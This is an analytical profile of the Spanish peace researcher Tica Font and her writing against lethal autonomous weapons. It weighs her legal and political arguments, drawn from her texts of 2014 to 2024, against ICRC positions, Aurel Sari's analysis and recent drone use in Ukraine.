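# Tica Font's writing and campaigning against killer robots and military AI

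## Who Tica Font is and what she has written about weapons and AI

Tica Font Gregori (born 1956) is a Spanish peace researcher who has argued since at least 2014 that killer robots, weapons that can choose and attack targets without a human decision, should be illegal. She trained as a physicist and works mainly on defence economics: military budgets, the arms industry and the arms trade. As of June 2026 she is president of the Centre Delàs d'Estudis per la Pau, a peace research centre in Barcelona that takes part in the international campaign for a treaty against killer robots. She writes about these weapons primarily as something that defence ministries and companies have decided to develop and that governments could still decide to stop.

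### Career and the Centre Delàs

Tica Font was born in La Vall d'Uixó, in the province of Castellón, and earned a physics degree at the University of Valencia. The fullest outline of her career is in *Tica Font*, a June 2026 interview in Ara Balears. She has been president of the Centre Delàs, director of the Institut Català Internacional per la Pau (ICIP) and president of the Catalan Federation of Peace NGOs.

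The Parliament of Catalonia created ICIP, a public institute, in 2007 to carry out research on peace and to support public administrations and civil society. Parliament and the Catalan government between them choose its board. Font was ICIP's director by the end of 2014, when she signed the essay *Nuevas formas de guerra y de control de la población* ("New forms of war and of control of the population") under that title (Font, 2014). ICIP (2018), announcing Kristian Herbolzheimer as her successor, wrote that she had left "last April". The announcement is dated 16 January 2018, which points to April 2017, but the months on ICIP's site are unreliable. For example, ICIP (2016) reported a board meeting of Tuesday 13 December under the date 14 January 2016, eleven months too early. If the 2018 announcement also has the wrong month, Font may have left in April 2018.

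The Centre Delàs dates from 1999, and Xarxanet's *Tica Font*, an interview on a Catalan news site for non-profit organisations, names Font as one of its founders. In January 2024 she still signed *Inteligencia artificial y armas autónomas* (Font, 2024) as "founder and researcher", without mentioning the presidency. She may have become president later, though an author's note is weak evidence for this.

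The centre began in association with the Girona branch of Justícia i Pau, a Catholic justice and peace organisation. It is named after Josep Manuel Delàs, an army officer who had belonged to the Unión Militar Democrática, a clandestine group of officers opposed to the Franco dictatorship, and who later became a pacifist and presided over Justícia i Pau. Its researchers study the economic, social and political effects of militarism. They have published more than fifty reports on topics including military spending, arms exports and the banks that finance arms makers. One report, on the financing of weapons for the war in Yemen, won the Desalambre prize for NGO research in 2021. The centre also campaigns, as a member of the international coalition against nuclear weapons and by helping to run a yearly day of action on military spending. It produces teaching material for secondary schools, which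 *Educació per la Pau*, a notice from the Catalan trade union La Intersindical, recommends for its "antimilitarist" perspective. Font therefore writes as an advocate within an organisation that wants less military spending, regardless of the technology involved.

### The weapons, the law and the negotiations

An autonomous weapon, which campaigners call a killer robot, is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Sharkey and Brehm, in *Quan perdem el control de la nostra humanitat*, an article for ICIP's magazine, and the international lawyer López-Jacoiste (2024), in *Las nuevas tecnologías emergentes y los conflictos armados*, define it in almost the same words, though they otherwise differ in outlook. The weapon's software compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, a pattern such as the shape of a vehicle or the features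 of a person, and the weapon attacks when it finds a match. The person who activates it does not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when and where. Font divides the work into five tasks: finding possible targets, choosing one, tracking it, deciding to attack and attacking. In older systems soldiers choose the target and decide to attack, while an autonomous weapon carries out all five tasks.

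Some weapons are hard to classify under this definition. In *Componentes tecnológicos de la nueva militarización* (2022), Pere Brunet, a retired professor at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya and a colleague of Font's at the Centre Delàs, sorts armed drones by the operator's role. An operator "in the loop" chooses the target and orders the attack. An operator "on the loop" has a limited time to accept or reject the drone's proposal. An "out of the loop" drone acts without consulting anyone. Brunet also distinguishes what a machine is built to do from how its owners use it. His example is the Israeli Harop, a loitering munition, which is a cross between a drone and a missile that circles over an area until a target appears or an operator assigns one. The Harop can fly autonomously or under human control, depending on the software its users activate. An inspector could not tell from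 the airframe which kind of weapon it was, which complicates any ban based on the definition.

International humanitarian law, which includes the Geneva Conventions as its best-known part, limits how the parties to a war may fight. Few of its rules concern weapons as such. Font cites two general ones, using the International Committee of the Red Cross's numbering. Rule 70 forbids means of warfare that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and rule 71 forbids weapons that are by nature indiscriminate because they cannot be directed at a specific military target. Treaties ban some other weapons by name. Font lists chemical and biological weapons, anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, although the nuclear-armed states have not joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

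In each attack, the rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to spare fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to go on. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Font adds responsibility, which requires that an identifiable person answer for an unlawful attack. The Martens clause, which dates from 1899, covers weapons that no treaty mentions and keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience. López Oneto (2024) treats it as the baseline for autonomous weapons because no treaty deals with them specifically.

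States have sought such a treaty mainly within the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework agreement with separate protocols on particular arms, including one that bans lasers designed to blind. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, first in informal meetings and since 2017 in a group of governmental experts. They work by consensus, so a handful of unwilling governments can hold up a new protocol indefinitely. More than a decade after the talks began, Escriña (2025), in *Hacia un marco ético para las guerras algorítmicas*, still described a gap in international rules and blamed rivalry between the major powers for part of the difficulty.

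Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, presses governments for a treaty. TEDIC's *Armas Autónomas Letales y su prohibición* (2022), a study guide from a Paraguayan digital-rights group, dates the coalition to 2012. The prologue to Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez's *Inteligencia artificial y armas letales autónomas* (2018) gives a first-hand account of how it began. The organisations met in New York in October, on the anniversary of the ban on anti-personnel mines, and the prologue's writer gave a talk there on the dangers of autonomous weapons. Seven of them, including Human Rights Watch, the Nobel Women's Initiative, Mine Action Canada and Pugwash, then agreed to lead a campaign, which they launched at the British Parliament the following April. Several of the founders knew from the landmine campaign that such a coalition could win a treaty. Membership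 later passed one hundred organisations, according to Revista IDEES's undated article *Killer robots*. The Centre Delàs represents the same cause in Spain.

### Her texts from 2014 to 2026

Font's first essay on the subject appeared in *Boletín ECOS* no. 29, the issue for December 2014 to February 2015. She wrote it alone, reworking her chapter on the right to peace from a book published in Zaragoza earlier in 2014. The first part deals with surveillance after the attacks of September 2001 and Edward Snowden's disclosures of 2013, the second with private military companies, and only the last third with robots. Font traces all these developments to the period after the Cold War, when budgets were falling and defence ministries and arms companies sought to stay superior with fewer soldiers by hiring contractors and building machines.

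Font raises the same concern about accountability when she writes about military contractors and about robots. She recounts how employees of the American company DynCorp in Bosnia bought and trafficked girls, and how the company dismissed the worker who reported it. Courts convicted soldiers of abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but no employee of the two contractors involved. Such firms, she writes, answer to their shareholders and not to parliament. A few pages later, she asks who would answer for a war crime committed by a lethal autonomous robot.

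Font distinguishes between remotely piloted drones and autonomous robots. She held that the underlying problem with the remotely piloted aircraft the United States was then using in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia was their use rather than the weapon itself, because they were killing suspects without trial, often on the territory of states that had not agreed to it. She argued that autonomous robots, which she described at the time as the coming generation and not yet much developed, had to be declared illegal if their programming could not guarantee respect for humanitarian law. Her institute, ICIP, also published a collection on armed drones, *El arma de moda*, by Pigrau, Baqués and colleagues, which Font cites as a work of 2014. It covers targeted killings, foreign policy and the American campaign in Pakistan, and she was still drawing on its chapters a decade later.

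Font then co-wrote two publications. *Nuevas armas contra la ética y las personas* ("New weapons against ethics and people"), published in 2019 as the Centre Delàs's report no. 39, covers armed and autonomous drones. She wrote it with Brunet, Xavi Mojal and Joaquín Rodríguez, who had written the 2018 book on lethal autonomous weapons with Roser Martínez Quirante. In 2021 Brunet, Font and Rodríguez wrote *Robots asesinos, 18 preguntas y respuestas* ("Killer robots, 18 questions and answers"), which the Stop Killer Robots campaign, the Centre Delàs and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona published together. The citations don't show who wrote which parts. Brunet lists himself first when he cites the 2019 report, while Font lists Rodríguez first and herself third. Claims found only in these two texts can therefore be attributed only to the co-authors as a group.

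Font wrote about the subject again, this time under her own name, in *Papeles de relaciones ecosociales y cambio global*, no. 164 (winter 2023/24), which went to press in January 2024. FUHEM, the Madrid foundation that published the 2014 bulletin, also publishes the journal. The twelve-page article is her most complete statement on autonomous weapons, and she ends it by demanding a legally binding instrument to prohibit their development and use.

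Much of the 2024 article repeats Font's 2014 essay, sometimes in nearly identical sentences. The repeated material includes the list of people who might be to blame for a robot's crime (programmer, manufacturer, soldier, politician, private user), the explanation of proportionality, the defence of human emotion as a safeguard and the phrase "low cost" for wars that spare one's own soldiers. The technical part is new. In 2014 Font wrote about robots that people program, and doubted whether anyone could program human judgement into them. By 2024 she was writing about neural networks that learn from data, whose errors nobody can trace to a particular fault. Here she seems to draw heavily on Brunet, who had written in the same journal two years earlier that AI systems have a "guaranteed" probability of error. Font repeats the expression in her conclusions, along with his term for autonomy that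 is built into a machine. Her legal and moral conclusions predate this account of the technology. That does not make them wrong, but advances in AI since 2014 have not so far led her to revise them.

The interview with Xarxanet was online by 9 May 2024. It covers the same topics as the article in simpler language. Unlike the article, it also describes how the Centre Delàs campaigns and which governments Font thinks might be persuaded. It records her views in her own words, but without the references that support the written pieces.

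Font's other recent work covers a wide range of subjects. *Reptes per sobreviure* ("Challenges for survival"), an opinion piece she wrote with Pere Ortega of the Centre Delàs for the newspaper *Público*, discusses the prospects for peace amid a crisis of civilisation that includes climate change and exhausted resources. Font and Ortega blame neoliberal thinking for this crisis. In the June 2026 interview with Ara Balears, given around a peace conference in Mallorca, Font talks about European rearmament, Russia, Gaza, Iran and the Spanish defence budget, but does not mention AI.

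## Why she says a machine cannot lawfully decide to kill

In her January 2024 article, Font first describes how autonomous weapons choose their targets, then examines whether they can comply with the principles of responsibility, distinction and proportionality. She argues that if they cannot, they are indiscriminate and should be illegal. She judges the weapons by existing law and does not consider how lawyers might adapt it to new technology.

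### Automated and autonomous weapons

Font first sets aside the automated weapons that armies already use. A missile defence system detects an incoming missile by radar and fires once it comes within a certain distance. Sentry guns, which she says South Korea and Israel use, are turrets that detect an approaching person or vehicle with sensors, give a warning and fire if the intruder does not turn back. They tell people from animals by height, body shape and speed. No human orders the shot, because there is no time to ask. But people wrote the rules in advance, and if the weapon fails, engineers can find and correct the faulty parameter. In her interview with Xarxanet, Font compares such weapons to a washing machine, which carries out fixed steps and does not decide whether the laundry needs spinning.

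In Font's account, an autonomous weapon relies on a deep neural network, a program with many adjustable values (she speaks of hundreds of millions). Training adjusts these values until the program's answers match a large set of examples. Nobody writes a rule for what a combatant looks like. Font concludes that some error is inherent in the method. When the network fails, nobody can tell which artificial neuron or group of neurons was at fault, which is why engineers call it a black box. She compares it with machine translation, which is useful because a person checks the result, whereas nobody checks an autonomous weapon's output before it fires.

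Most definitions of autonomous weapons do not require machine learning. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers a weapon autonomous if it selects and attacks targets by itself, whatever its software. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts mines, the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles and some loitering munitions as autonomous, or as having autonomous modes, and says the technology can be rudimentary. An ICRC explainer adds that air-defence systems generally use simple rule-based software. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that governments are discussing in Geneva, characterises these weapons by their ability to "identify, select, and engage a target", without mentioning machine learning.

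Under these definitions, Font's sentry guns and missile defences are autonomous weapons. She uses a similar definition herself a few pages later, worded much like the ICRC (2021) position, which she cites. Her article therefore has two definitions, and the one based on neural networks leaves out a turret that shoots people by fixed rules. That omission is awkward for someone who wants a ban, but it weakens her legal argument only slightly, since none of her three tests depends on neural networks. A gun that measures height, shape and speed may distinguish a person from a goat, but none of those measurements shows whether the person is a soldier.

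### The five tasks

Font uses English military names for the five tasks in an attack: *find*, *fix*, *track*, *target* and *engage*. She writes that loitering drones and swarms are well suited to *find*, which produces a list of potential targets. She calls *fix* (choosing the target) and *target* (deciding to attack) critical because they determine who may die and whether the attack goes ahead. She also says that an operator has limited time to stop an automated weapon and cannot stop an autonomous one.

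Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, examines the same sequence in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) and finds the division of labour less clear. Even with a fully autonomous weapon, people decide which categories of object count as targets, build the target profile and set how close a match must be. Font's statement that humans supervise none of the five tasks is therefore too strong if it covers this preparation, and in the Xarxanet interview she accepts that people design the system and enter possible targets. In Sari's analysis, the machine rather than a person carries out "individuation", which means confirming that the particular object in front of the sensor is the lawful target. This can happen only after launch. Sari defends some of these weapons, but he agrees with Font that no person has chosen the individual target.

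Font presents loitering munitions as autonomous weapons that already exist, but they don't meet her own definition when used as she describes. She explains that a human operator stays involved throughout and makes the decision to attack.

Sari gives a better example, the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars. Its users can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, searching for radar emissions, and compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals. It dives on a match but breaks off if the radar stops emitting. The Harpy performs all five of Font's tasks, yet matching signals against a library looks more like her washing machine than her black box. Another Israeli weapon, the SPICE-250 guided bomb, comes closer to her description. In one mode, it learns the characteristics of target types before the strike and compares them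 with what its seeker detects.

Sari describes both as weapons for use against objects. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and almost always with a supervising operator who can intervene. Font's argument about killing people therefore mostly concerns weapons that armies might field next. The sentry guns would be an exception if they work as she describes, but she classes them as automated.

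### What a built-in error rate means

Font calls the probability of error "significant" but gives no figure. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10,000 people live in an area and 100 of them are combatants. A classifier that is right 99% of the time about each group would flag 99 of the combatants. It would also flag 1% of the 9,900 civilians, which is another 99 people, so half of those it marked for attack would be civilians.

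The result depends heavily on how rare combatants are. If *p* is the share of combatants in the population and *a* is the classifier's accuracy for both groups, the civilian share of the people flagged is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) + *pa*].

With 1,000 combatants among the 10,000 people, the same classifier flags 990 combatants and 90 civilians, so about 8% of the people it flags are civilians. With the original 100 combatants and an accuracy of 99.9%, the share is about 9%.

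The same arithmetic applies to a soldier who is right 99% of the time, so it is not by itself an argument against machines. But it does show why Font's comparison with translation matters. Analysts who investigate the 198 people flagged may discover many of the mistakes, but nobody can correct them if a weapon fires at each match. The mistakes would also fall unevenly across the civilian population, because a system that looks for armed men will tend to pick out herdsmen, hunters and guards.

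The black-box argument is legally weaker. No rule requires a commander to trace an error to particular neurons. The ICRC asks whether the user can sufficiently understand, predict and explain the weapon's effects, and extensive testing could in principle show how a network behaves even if its inner workings remain unclear. But the ICRC comes close to Font's conclusion on weapons that keep learning after activation and on swarms whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict. It compares using a weapon that its user cannot understand or predict to "blind firing". Tests may also fail to show how a weapon will behave in war, where the enemy will try to deceive its sensors or hack its software.

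### Responsibility

Font explains distinction with the example of a Pashtun shepherd who carries a Kalashnikov. The example also raises the question of who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon mistook him for a Taliban fighter and killed him. Investigators would normally look at the person who fired and the officer who gave the order, but here the machine chose the target, and a court cannot try or punish a machine. Font expects suspicion to fall first on the soldier in charge of the system, who may not have activated it or known anything about the shepherd's intentions. Unless someone could prove recklessness, she thinks, the soldier would not be held responsible, and the victims would lose their rights to truth, justice and reparation.

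Many lawyers reply that people remain responsible whatever the machine does. The ICRC says that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and stays accountable for it. Font's allies also support this principle. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the Geneva talks in March, welcomed draft wording under which responsibility cannot pass to machines.

In *Del riesgo algorítmico al daño irreversible*, the Colombian jurist Diana Matar Khalil (2026) adds a theory of how blame would work. Under the Colombian criminal-law doctrine of the "position of guarantor", a person who has a legal duty to prevent a harm and can do so can be liable for failing to act. She extends this to states, military authorities and, in some areas, developers. She argues that once they can foresee that an algorithm may cause harm, they must act to reduce the risk, starting at the design stage.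 She concludes that existing law provides enough tools.

This reply uses Font's technical premise against her, because a commander can foresee error if it is guaranteed. An officer who knew the figures in the invented example and released the weapon anyway could hardly claim surprise at the civilian deaths, and might well meet the standard of recklessness that Font mentions. The ICRC reaches a similar result by treating activation as the start of the attack, so the user must make sure, before switching the weapon on, that every strike it might carry out would be lawful. Whoever activated the weapon in a valley where herdsmen carry rifles would then be to blame for the shepherd's death.

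The law already makes people responsible for these weapons, but Font still has a point about enforcement, because convicting them could be very hard. A prosecutor would need to show what the officer knew about a system whose errors its own makers may be unable to explain. Matar Khalil's extension of the guarantor doctrine to military AI is a proposal based largely on Colombian case law. The ICRC's paper expressly leaves out the problem of holding users to account.

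### Distinction

Under the rule of distinction, the weapon would have to tell the shepherd from a Taliban fighter. Font adds that it would have to tell a hunter from a combatant, a security guard from a civilian who has joined the fighting, and a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy. It would also have to recognise fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender. She argues that each of these judgments depends on context and intentions, which software cannot interpret.

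The ICRC gives examples that support her argument. A camera would record the same theft whether a civilian stole weapons from a military base for personal gain or to help the enemy, but the civilian loses protection from attack only in the second case, and only during the theft. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one preparing to shoulder a weapon and shoot. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states regard it as surrender and others as a request to talk. A fighter can also go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, after the user has activated the weapon.

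These cases support Font's argument better than the error rate does, because more training data would not help if the sensors never record the fact on which the law depends. Sari describes the SPICE-250 as classifying targets by features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. Such proxies work well for an enemy air-defence radar, which is a military object by nature, but poorly for a man with a rifle in places where civilians carry rifles too. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a person must be presumed to be a civilian in cases of doubt. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

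A soldier watching the shepherd on a screen may not know his intentions either, but the soldier is considering this particular man and can decide to wait and keep watching. Whether machines would behave better than soldiers is a separate dispute.

### Proportionality

Font describes proportionality as a human judgement that rests on common sense and good faith. Citing the legal scholar Markus Wagner, she says no consensus is possible on how many civilian deaths are "excessive", because the answer depends on the values of whoever makes the calculation. She doubts that an algorithm could make this judgement, now or in the future.

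As it stands, this argument applies equally to human commanders, because if proportionality is simply subjective, they have no correct answer to find either. Font's 2014 essay has a sounder version, which the later article omits. She wrote there that one must examine whether the person who decided on the attack was reasonably well informed and made reasonable use of the information. On that reading, commanders must make a reasonable judgement rather than find one correct number, and the problem with an autonomous weapon is that no person makes that judgement about the actual strike.

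According to the ICRC, the same difficulty arises because expected harm depends on who is near the target when the weapon strikes, and the user does not know in advance where or when that will be. Sari thinks that machines can take over parts of the legal assessment, but he acknowledges wide agreement that judging proportionality is beyond current systems. One of his possible solutions is to program the weapon to break off whenever civilians or civilian objects are at risk, so that it never has to weigh lives against military advantage. This would make the weapon much less useful, and it would work only if the weapon could reliably recognise civilians, which is plausible far out at sea but doubtful in the shepherd's village.

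### From the three tests to illegality

Font concludes that weapons which cannot comply with the three principles "are indiscriminate" and should therefore be illegal. She reaches this conclusion too quickly, because the law defines an indiscriminate weapon as one that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. A weapon does not become indiscriminate just because prosecutors cannot find a culprit, and a disproportionate attack is normally a fault in how someone used a weapon. Of her three principles, distinction most directly supports her conclusion.

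An error rate in tests does not settle whether a weapon is lawful, because the same software could be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. Every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing, and Matar Khalil starts from the premise that war has never been free of risk. The ICRC judges whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature according to the normal or expected circumstances of its use. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to recognise a type of enemy submarine, but a weapon designed to recognise the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

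For this reason the ICRC proposes to ban only those autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand and predict, and those designed or used to attack people. It would restrict the rest to striking objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, with limits on duration and area. The UN Secretary-General and the Geneva expert group also separate weapons to prohibit from weapons to regulate, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. The distinction has not yet become law. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a November conference in Geneva failed to open treaty negotiations.

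Font asks for a ban on all autonomous weapons. Sari shows that this position depends on the premise that only humans may make legal determinations about a target. If that is so, no autonomous weapon can ever be lawful, because the machine confirms each target after launch. Sari sees this result as a reason to reject the premise, while Font would accept the result. The ICRC's reasoning supports her on weapons that hunt people, but she would also have to explain why a person must approve each strike on an active enemy radar by a weapon like the Harpy, and her three tests do not explain this.

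### How the argument changed after 2014

The 2014 essay already contains the three tests of responsibility, proportionality and distinction, but not the machine-learning argument. On distinction, Font pointed out that fighters in current wars often wear no uniform and mix with civilians, so a robot would have to judge their intentions as well as their appearance.

Machine learning weakened the basis for Font's doubt that anyone could program such judgement, because a network can learn to recognise surrender from examples without anyone writing a rule for it. The 2024 article answers that learned recognition brings errors of its own that are hard to explain. But in 2014 Font was writing about any robot that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, including one that follows fixed rules. By later tying autonomy to neural networks, she limited her technical argument to robots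 that use them, while her legal argument still applies to both kinds.

Her demand also became firmer. In 2014 she described three camps: people who trusted science to make the robots lawful, more cautious people who wanted research to stop, and "the most radical", who wanted a ban on research and production. She herself wanted the robots outlawed if their algorithms could not guarantee respect for the law. The 2024 conclusion is still conditional, but the condition is now that the weapons *cannot* comply, and a call for a ban follows. The older wording is easier to defend because the developers of an anti-personnel weapon would have to show that it can tell the shepherd from the fighter, while under the newer wording Font has to show that no such weapon ever could.

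## Why she says robots make war easier to start

Font thinks robots make governments more willing to go to war, so a weapon could worry her even if it passed all three of her legal tests. In 2014 she made this argument about both remotely piloted drones and autonomous weapons, although she wanted to outlaw only the autonomous ones.

### Armed drones

Font wrote in 2014 that American drone strikes on terrorism suspects looked more like a police operation ending in murder than an act of war. On this view, the wrong is the decision to kill a suspect without trial, and it would have been the same if the CIA had sent a helicopter. An army could lawfully use the same drone against enemy tanks. Her main objection to an autonomous weapon is that no person decides whom it kills. Better orders would not remove this objection, because it is about how the weapon works.

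Font's institute, ICIP, took a similar position on drones earlier that year. *The military use of drones and their use in acts of war* (2014), an editorial in its magazine, said drones were hard to regulate because they are not always weapons. For the time being, ICIP preferred to restrict their use rather than eliminate them. But the editorial also warned against "catastrophic sensationalism" about robots, because no drone would soon pass Alan Turing's test of whether people can tell a machine from a human. That is the wrong test for a weapon, since the Harpy can find and attack a radar without being able to pass it. By the end of the year Font, the institute's director, was nevertheless calling for a conditional ban on autonomous robots.

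The two kinds of weapon are harder to separate in practice. Font described the American Reaper drone as able to take off, fly to a destination and land by itself, carrying up to six missiles, while the soldier in charge attends to other parts of the mission. Her co-author Rodríguez Álvarez (2022), in *La sociedad civil ante el desafío del armamento letal autónomo*, cites a 2018 Red Cross count of about 130 autonomous weapon systems and seems to include the Reaper among them as semi-autonomous.

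In a newer example, Ukraine has been testing drones that locate soldiers, follow them and wait for a final order to attack, according to ElHuffPost's *Ucrania prueba drones con IA que identifican y apuntan a personas* (2026). In her interview with Xarxanet, Font described the basic demand as "a human pressing the button", and these drones meet it. Yet in her 2024 article she treats choosing the target as critical too, and the drone has already picked out a person before the operator decides anything. Brunet warns that people tend to follow a machine's suggestions without checking them. Font's requirement that a person make both decisions is therefore a better safeguard than requiring only that a person press the button.

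Armed drones have also spread far beyond the country whose strikes she was criticising. The 2024 CNTR Monitor, a German publication on arms control, counts three countries that had deployed them by 2014 (the United States, Israel and the United Kingdom), nine by 2016 and twelve by 2019. In July 2020 Agnès Callamard, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that the world had entered a "second drone age". She said that drones had multiplied without regulation or control, and cited the killing of Iranian general Qassem Soleimani that January, according to Diario Digital's *Denuncian en la ONU proliferación de drones para ejecuciones extrajudiciales* (2020). Spain's army is now due to receive 147 Tarsis surveillance drones that could also fire, according to Euronews' *El dron español que espía y dispara llegará en 2028* (2026). By Font's 2014 reasoning,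 the important questions are whom Spain would use them against and who would decide.

### Distance and the 2019 report

Font and her co-authors cite their 2019 report on armed and autonomous drones in later articles. Brunet cites it when discussing modern conflicts in which states combine fighting with cyberattacks, economic pressure, propaganda and election interference. Rodríguez Álvarez cites it when discussing the missiles, tanks, ships and submarines that the major powers are developing to operate without a human controller. He also cites it on the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons, which is hard to carry out when nobody can trace how the software reached a decision. Font repeats its warning that autonomous weapons could operate outside narrow limits of time and place and adapt their behaviour to what they encounter.

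Distance is the point most relevant to starting wars. Citing the report, Brunet describes the American peace activist Medea Benjamin's view that people perceive less of the harm they do when they attack through a distant video camera. Font makes a similar claim in her 2024 article, following P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War*. She writes that soldiers can now wage war in shifts, then go home to have dinner and check their children's homework. She thinks that physical distance may weaken their sense of responsibility.

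Neither Font nor Brunet offers measurements of what operators feel. Artillery crews have long killed people they never saw, while a drone operator may watch one person for hours. Brunet replies that communications and image processing can distort what appears on the screen. Such distortion is a good reason to expect mistakes, but it does not show that operators care less.

### The argument about low-cost war

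Font argues that when a government sends robots instead of soldiers, fewer of its soldiers are killed or captured, so voters have less reason to object. In 2014 she added that a war without casualties at home gets little news coverage, so opinion polls never turn against it. By 2024 she was also writing that robots might prevent the fatigue a long war produces, an idea she takes from Pere Vilanova's chapter in the volume by Pigrau and colleagues.

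Politicians who don't have to write letters of condolence have less to lose by fighting, so they may try less hard to settle a conflict without violence, and wars become easier to start. Font calls this "low cost" war in political and ethical terms, and also in money, because a drone costs far less than a combat aircraft. Robots protect a country's own soldiers, but not the people who live where the fighting takes place. Font asks whether a society that wants to intervene abroad without losing its own soldiers values their lives above those of foreign civilians.

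The first steps of Font's argument are plausible, and people who disagree with her about much else could accept them. *Drones militares* (2014), an earlier Centre Delàs report on targeted killing, recognised that armed drones were useful to those who had them because they reduced casualties and financial costs. Before Font wrote her essay, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Noel Sharkey and three other academics founded, had asked governments to consider whether armed robots would lower the threshold for conflict.

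Political scientists use survey experiments to study questions such as whether voters tolerate more force when machines do the fighting. Randomly chosen groups read about the same attack, carried out by ground troops, piloted aircraft or drones, and say whether they approve. Font cites no such experiment. The comparison with piloted aircraft would be especially useful, because pilots who bomb an enemy without air defences also run little risk. Even a large difference in approval would not prove that governments start more wars, because people who approve of one strike may not accept a war.

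Font's main example is the American drone campaign, which allowed the United States to kill people in countries where it would have struggled to send an army. But she also writes that President Obama gave up his predecessor's "preventive wars", which had led to the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, and kept a secret, "surgical" war fought with drones. By her account, then, drones helped the United States use force in more places but also accompanied a move away from invasions. To show that drones increased violence overall, she would need to know whether each strike replaced a larger operation or no action at all.

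This argument applies whether a person or a machine chooses the target. A remotely piloted drone has no soldier on board either, and Font sets out most of the argument in the passage on drones in her 2014 essay. If making war easier to start were enough to justify a ban, it would justify banning armed drones as well. Autonomy could still make the effect larger, because each remotely piloted drone needs an operator's attention, whereas a few people could launch a swarm of hundreds that chose their own targets. The robot arms control committee's proposal fits this difference better than Font's. According to Rodríguez Álvarez, the committee wanted governments to discuss banning armed autonomous systems and limiting the range and weapons of systems with a human operator.

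Font's argument also depends on what one thinks of the wars that would become easier to start. Lower losses would help a government that wanted to stop a massacre as much as one that wanted to avoid negotiating, so readers who think governments sometimes intervene too little will find her conclusion less worrying.

Font writes that fewer dead soldiers need not mean fewer dead civilians, which is a more cautious claim than saying that robots move risk to civilians. Her colleague Brunet (2025) reports in *Science, new technologies and armed conflict* that civilians made up 60–75% of casualties in the Second World War and 90% in more recent conflicts. These percentages are weak evidence that robots move risk to civilians, because the civilian share can rise without more civilians dying. If a war killed 1,000 soldiers and 1,000 civilians, and robots would have saved 900 of the soldiers, the civilian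 share would rise from 50% to 91%. To support Font's argument, the number of civilian deaths would have to rise, either in each war or because there were more wars.

### The war in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both armies have used drones on an enormous scale to spare their own soldiers and kill the enemy's, yet both have still lost great numbers of soldiers. In the blog commentary *Drones y guerras*, Dans (2025) described thousands of drones operating every day and credited the technology with freezing the front. In *La "democratización" de la guerra*, a report for the news agency Europa Press, Zambrano (2026) called the effect of affordable and autonomous technology on the battlefield "democratisation". Font counts low prices among the temptations of robotic war, but they also help the country under attack afford the weapons, so a government that expects its enemy to have drones cannot count on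 a war without casualties.

The start of the war in Ukraine also fits her argument poorly. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022 with a large ground army, without waiting for machines that would spare its soldiers, though it may have expected a quick victory. Font had made a narrower prediction in 2014, when she expected drones to matter in Western interventions in support of local governments or militias, where the opponent could not strike back in kind. The war in Ukraine does not refute that prediction, but it suggests that fighting with few losses depends on having a great advantage in weapons, whether or not they are robotic.

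Ukraine also shows why a country might want autonomous weapons without wanting a war. Ukraine did not choose its war with Russia, and a state short of soldiers has good reason to let one operator control many drones. A drone that picks its own target also needs no radio link for the enemy to jam. Font's objection to wars of choice does not apply to such a country, so her case against its weapons has to rest on the legal tests and on ethics.

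That case now concerns the present as well as the future. In the interview with Xarxanet, online by May 2024, Font was almost sure that armies had used autonomous armed drones in Ukraine, but admitted that she had no fieldwork to show it. France 24's *'Civilians will be put in harm's way' expert warns* (2026) relayed an account from the magazine *New Scientist*, in which a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry described a test of fully autonomous drones in about 2024. The drones were set to destroy anything in a given area, and the industry figure said there were confirmed casualties. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford professor of digital ethics, told France 24 that such drones were "fully indiscriminate" and would not distinguish a combatant from a child. The account concerns a single test, but it makes Font's guess look reasonable.

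### Compassion and the armed child

Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that robots would behave better than soldiers, and Font accepts much of their argument. People in combat behave worst when they are afraid, angry or seeking revenge, and robots feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge. They would not rape or torture unless somebody programmed them to. They also have no lives to protect, so they don't need to shoot first. Font remarked in her 2014 essay that this reasoning, taken to its extreme, presents robots as a civilising force.

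She replies that robots also lack the compassion, pity, empathy and guilt that restrain soldiers, which makes killing easier. Her example is a child carrying a gun. An autonomous weapon might shoot, which might be lawful because the child is armed. A soldier might think of his own children and look for another way out, such as capturing the child.

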